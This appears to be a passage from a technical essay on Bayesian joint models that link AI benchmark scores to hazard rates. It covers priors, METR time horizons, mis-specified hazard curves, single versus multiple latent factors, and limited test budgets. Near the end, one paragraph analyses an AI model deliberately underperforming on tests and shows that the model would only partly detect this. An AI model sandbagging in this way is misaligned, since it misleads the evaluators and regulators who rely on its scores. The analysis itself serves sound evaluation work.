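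METR's time horizons had a similar problem until March 2026. METR had mistakenly included a penalty on steep success curves, which works like a prior centred on a slope of zero. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. METR's predictions improved when it instead pulled each slope toward the average for all AI models, and improved most with the common slope described earlier, so the problem came from centring the penalty on zero.

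Plentiful data can overcome a badly chosen prior. In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, the prior implied that success rates in coding and reasoning would differ by only around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions, a difference of 1.8 on that scale, and the estimates reflected this gap because there were about 8,000 answers. The data also outweigh the prior in the first part of the joint model, where hundreds of answers per AI model determine the run-to-run noise. But the information about β and τ comes from only twelve hazard rates.

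Luettgau and colleagues defend priors because they are explicit, so other researchers can criticise them. An ordinary regression assumes there is no measurement error, which is much harder to defend than a broad prior. But the case for using priors holds only if the modeller shows how the slope changes under several of them. For β, a prior standard deviation of 1 or 2 would be a sensible place to start.

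### When the hazard equation is wrong

Because hazard counts inform the capability estimates, a mistake in the hazard equation can distort them. Suppose that an AI model has a score of 3 and a true capability of 2.1, but unusually good safeguards cut its hazard rate by a factor of 7.4. That rate would be typical of a capability of 0.1. The joint model treats the low rate as evidence of low capability, so if τ is 1, it lowers its estimate from 2.1 to 1.6. If the modeller has assumed that capability explains nearly all the variation in hazard rates and set τ to 0.32, the estimate falls to 0.6.

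Assuming the wrong shape for the curve can also distort the estimates. If a hazard appears only above some threshold, a joint model that assumes a linear relationship can shift the capability estimates until the curve looks straighter than it is.

The method of composition estimates capability from the tests alone and passes the posterior draws to the hazard regression. This keeps hazard rates from influencing the capability estimates, but it brings the attenuation back. Passing on the unstandardised posterior means instead avoids both problems when the relationship is linear. A modeller can also fit the joint model and compare its capability estimates with those from the tests alone. If they differ noticeably for some AI model, its hazard rate is probably influencing its capability estimate more than it should.

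Safeguards also distort the capability estimate less when the test scores are reliable. With a λ of 0.98 and a τ of 1, the same safeguards would lower the estimate only from 2.10 to 2.06. Even then, an estimate that a regulator will compare with a safety limit should come from the tests alone, because good safeguards could otherwise make an AI model appear less capable.

### One latent factor or several

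The joint model reduces capability to a single number, but the hazard may depend on a narrower skill. Suppose that only hacking skill affects a hazard, with a slope of 1, and that hacking skill has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability. A joint model built on general tests would give a slope of 0.8. Adding test questions would make the estimates of general capability more precise, but the slope would stay at 0.8.

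*AI Cartography* found that a general ability accounted for much of what the six benchmarks had in common, but that the benchmark-specific abilities differed from it and from one another. AI models that used a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, did much better on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark and worse on the one specific to a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories. When Hardy, Reuel and colleagues ranked the models by general ability, only one AI model in the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. The choice of factor therefore matters most among the strongest AI models.

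Similarly, in METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. Nearly all of the difference came from a few research tasks that involve optimising code or training runs, which the model is particularly good at. Which figure better predicts a hazard depends on whether the hazard requires that kind of work.

A modeller can include two factors, each with its own slope. If the factors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each slope is about 67% larger than if they were uncorrelated. With a dozen AI models, it's usually better to choose tests that match the hazard and keep one factor.

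*AI Cartography* also found pairs of questions whose answers were more closely related than any of the six structures it tested could explain. The first part of the joint model assumes that answers are independent once capability is accounted for. If they aren't, a test contains less information about capability than the joint model calculates, and the correction is too small, as it was when two scores shared part of their error.

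### Elicitation shortfall and missing comparisons

No joint model can detect compression if every test used the same small budget. The test answers then depend only on the product bX_i, so a b of 0.625 with a slope of 1 fits exactly as well as a b of 1 with a slope of 1.6. Which pair the model favors would depend on the prior on b.

The same problem arises when groups of AI models have no tests in common. If two developers' AI models each took only one benchmark, and the benchmarks were different, one group's lower scores could reflect either a harder benchmark or weaker AI models. Hardy and colleagues warn that priors will still produce an estimate in such cases, but the data can't support it. Their leaderboard had 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, and nine of the AI models had taken all nine benchmarks, which helped put the rest on a common scale.

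Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. Suppose an AI model with a true capability of 2 deliberately scores 0 but has the hazard rate expected for its true capability. If τ is 1, the hazard data would raise its estimated capability from 0 to only about 0.5. The joint model attributes most of the excess hazard to ε_i because its equations assume that test errors are unrelated to the hazard.

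For ordinary limits on computation, a modeller can still estimate b by testing some AI models at both budgets, but the precision of the estimate depends heavily on which AI models are tested. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, four AI models with a typical spread of capability would give b with a standard error of about 0.20, which is too imprecise to distinguish 0.625 from 1 reliably. Testing two weak and two strong AI models, each 1.5 standard deviations from the average, would reduce the standard error to about 0.12 with the same number of tests.
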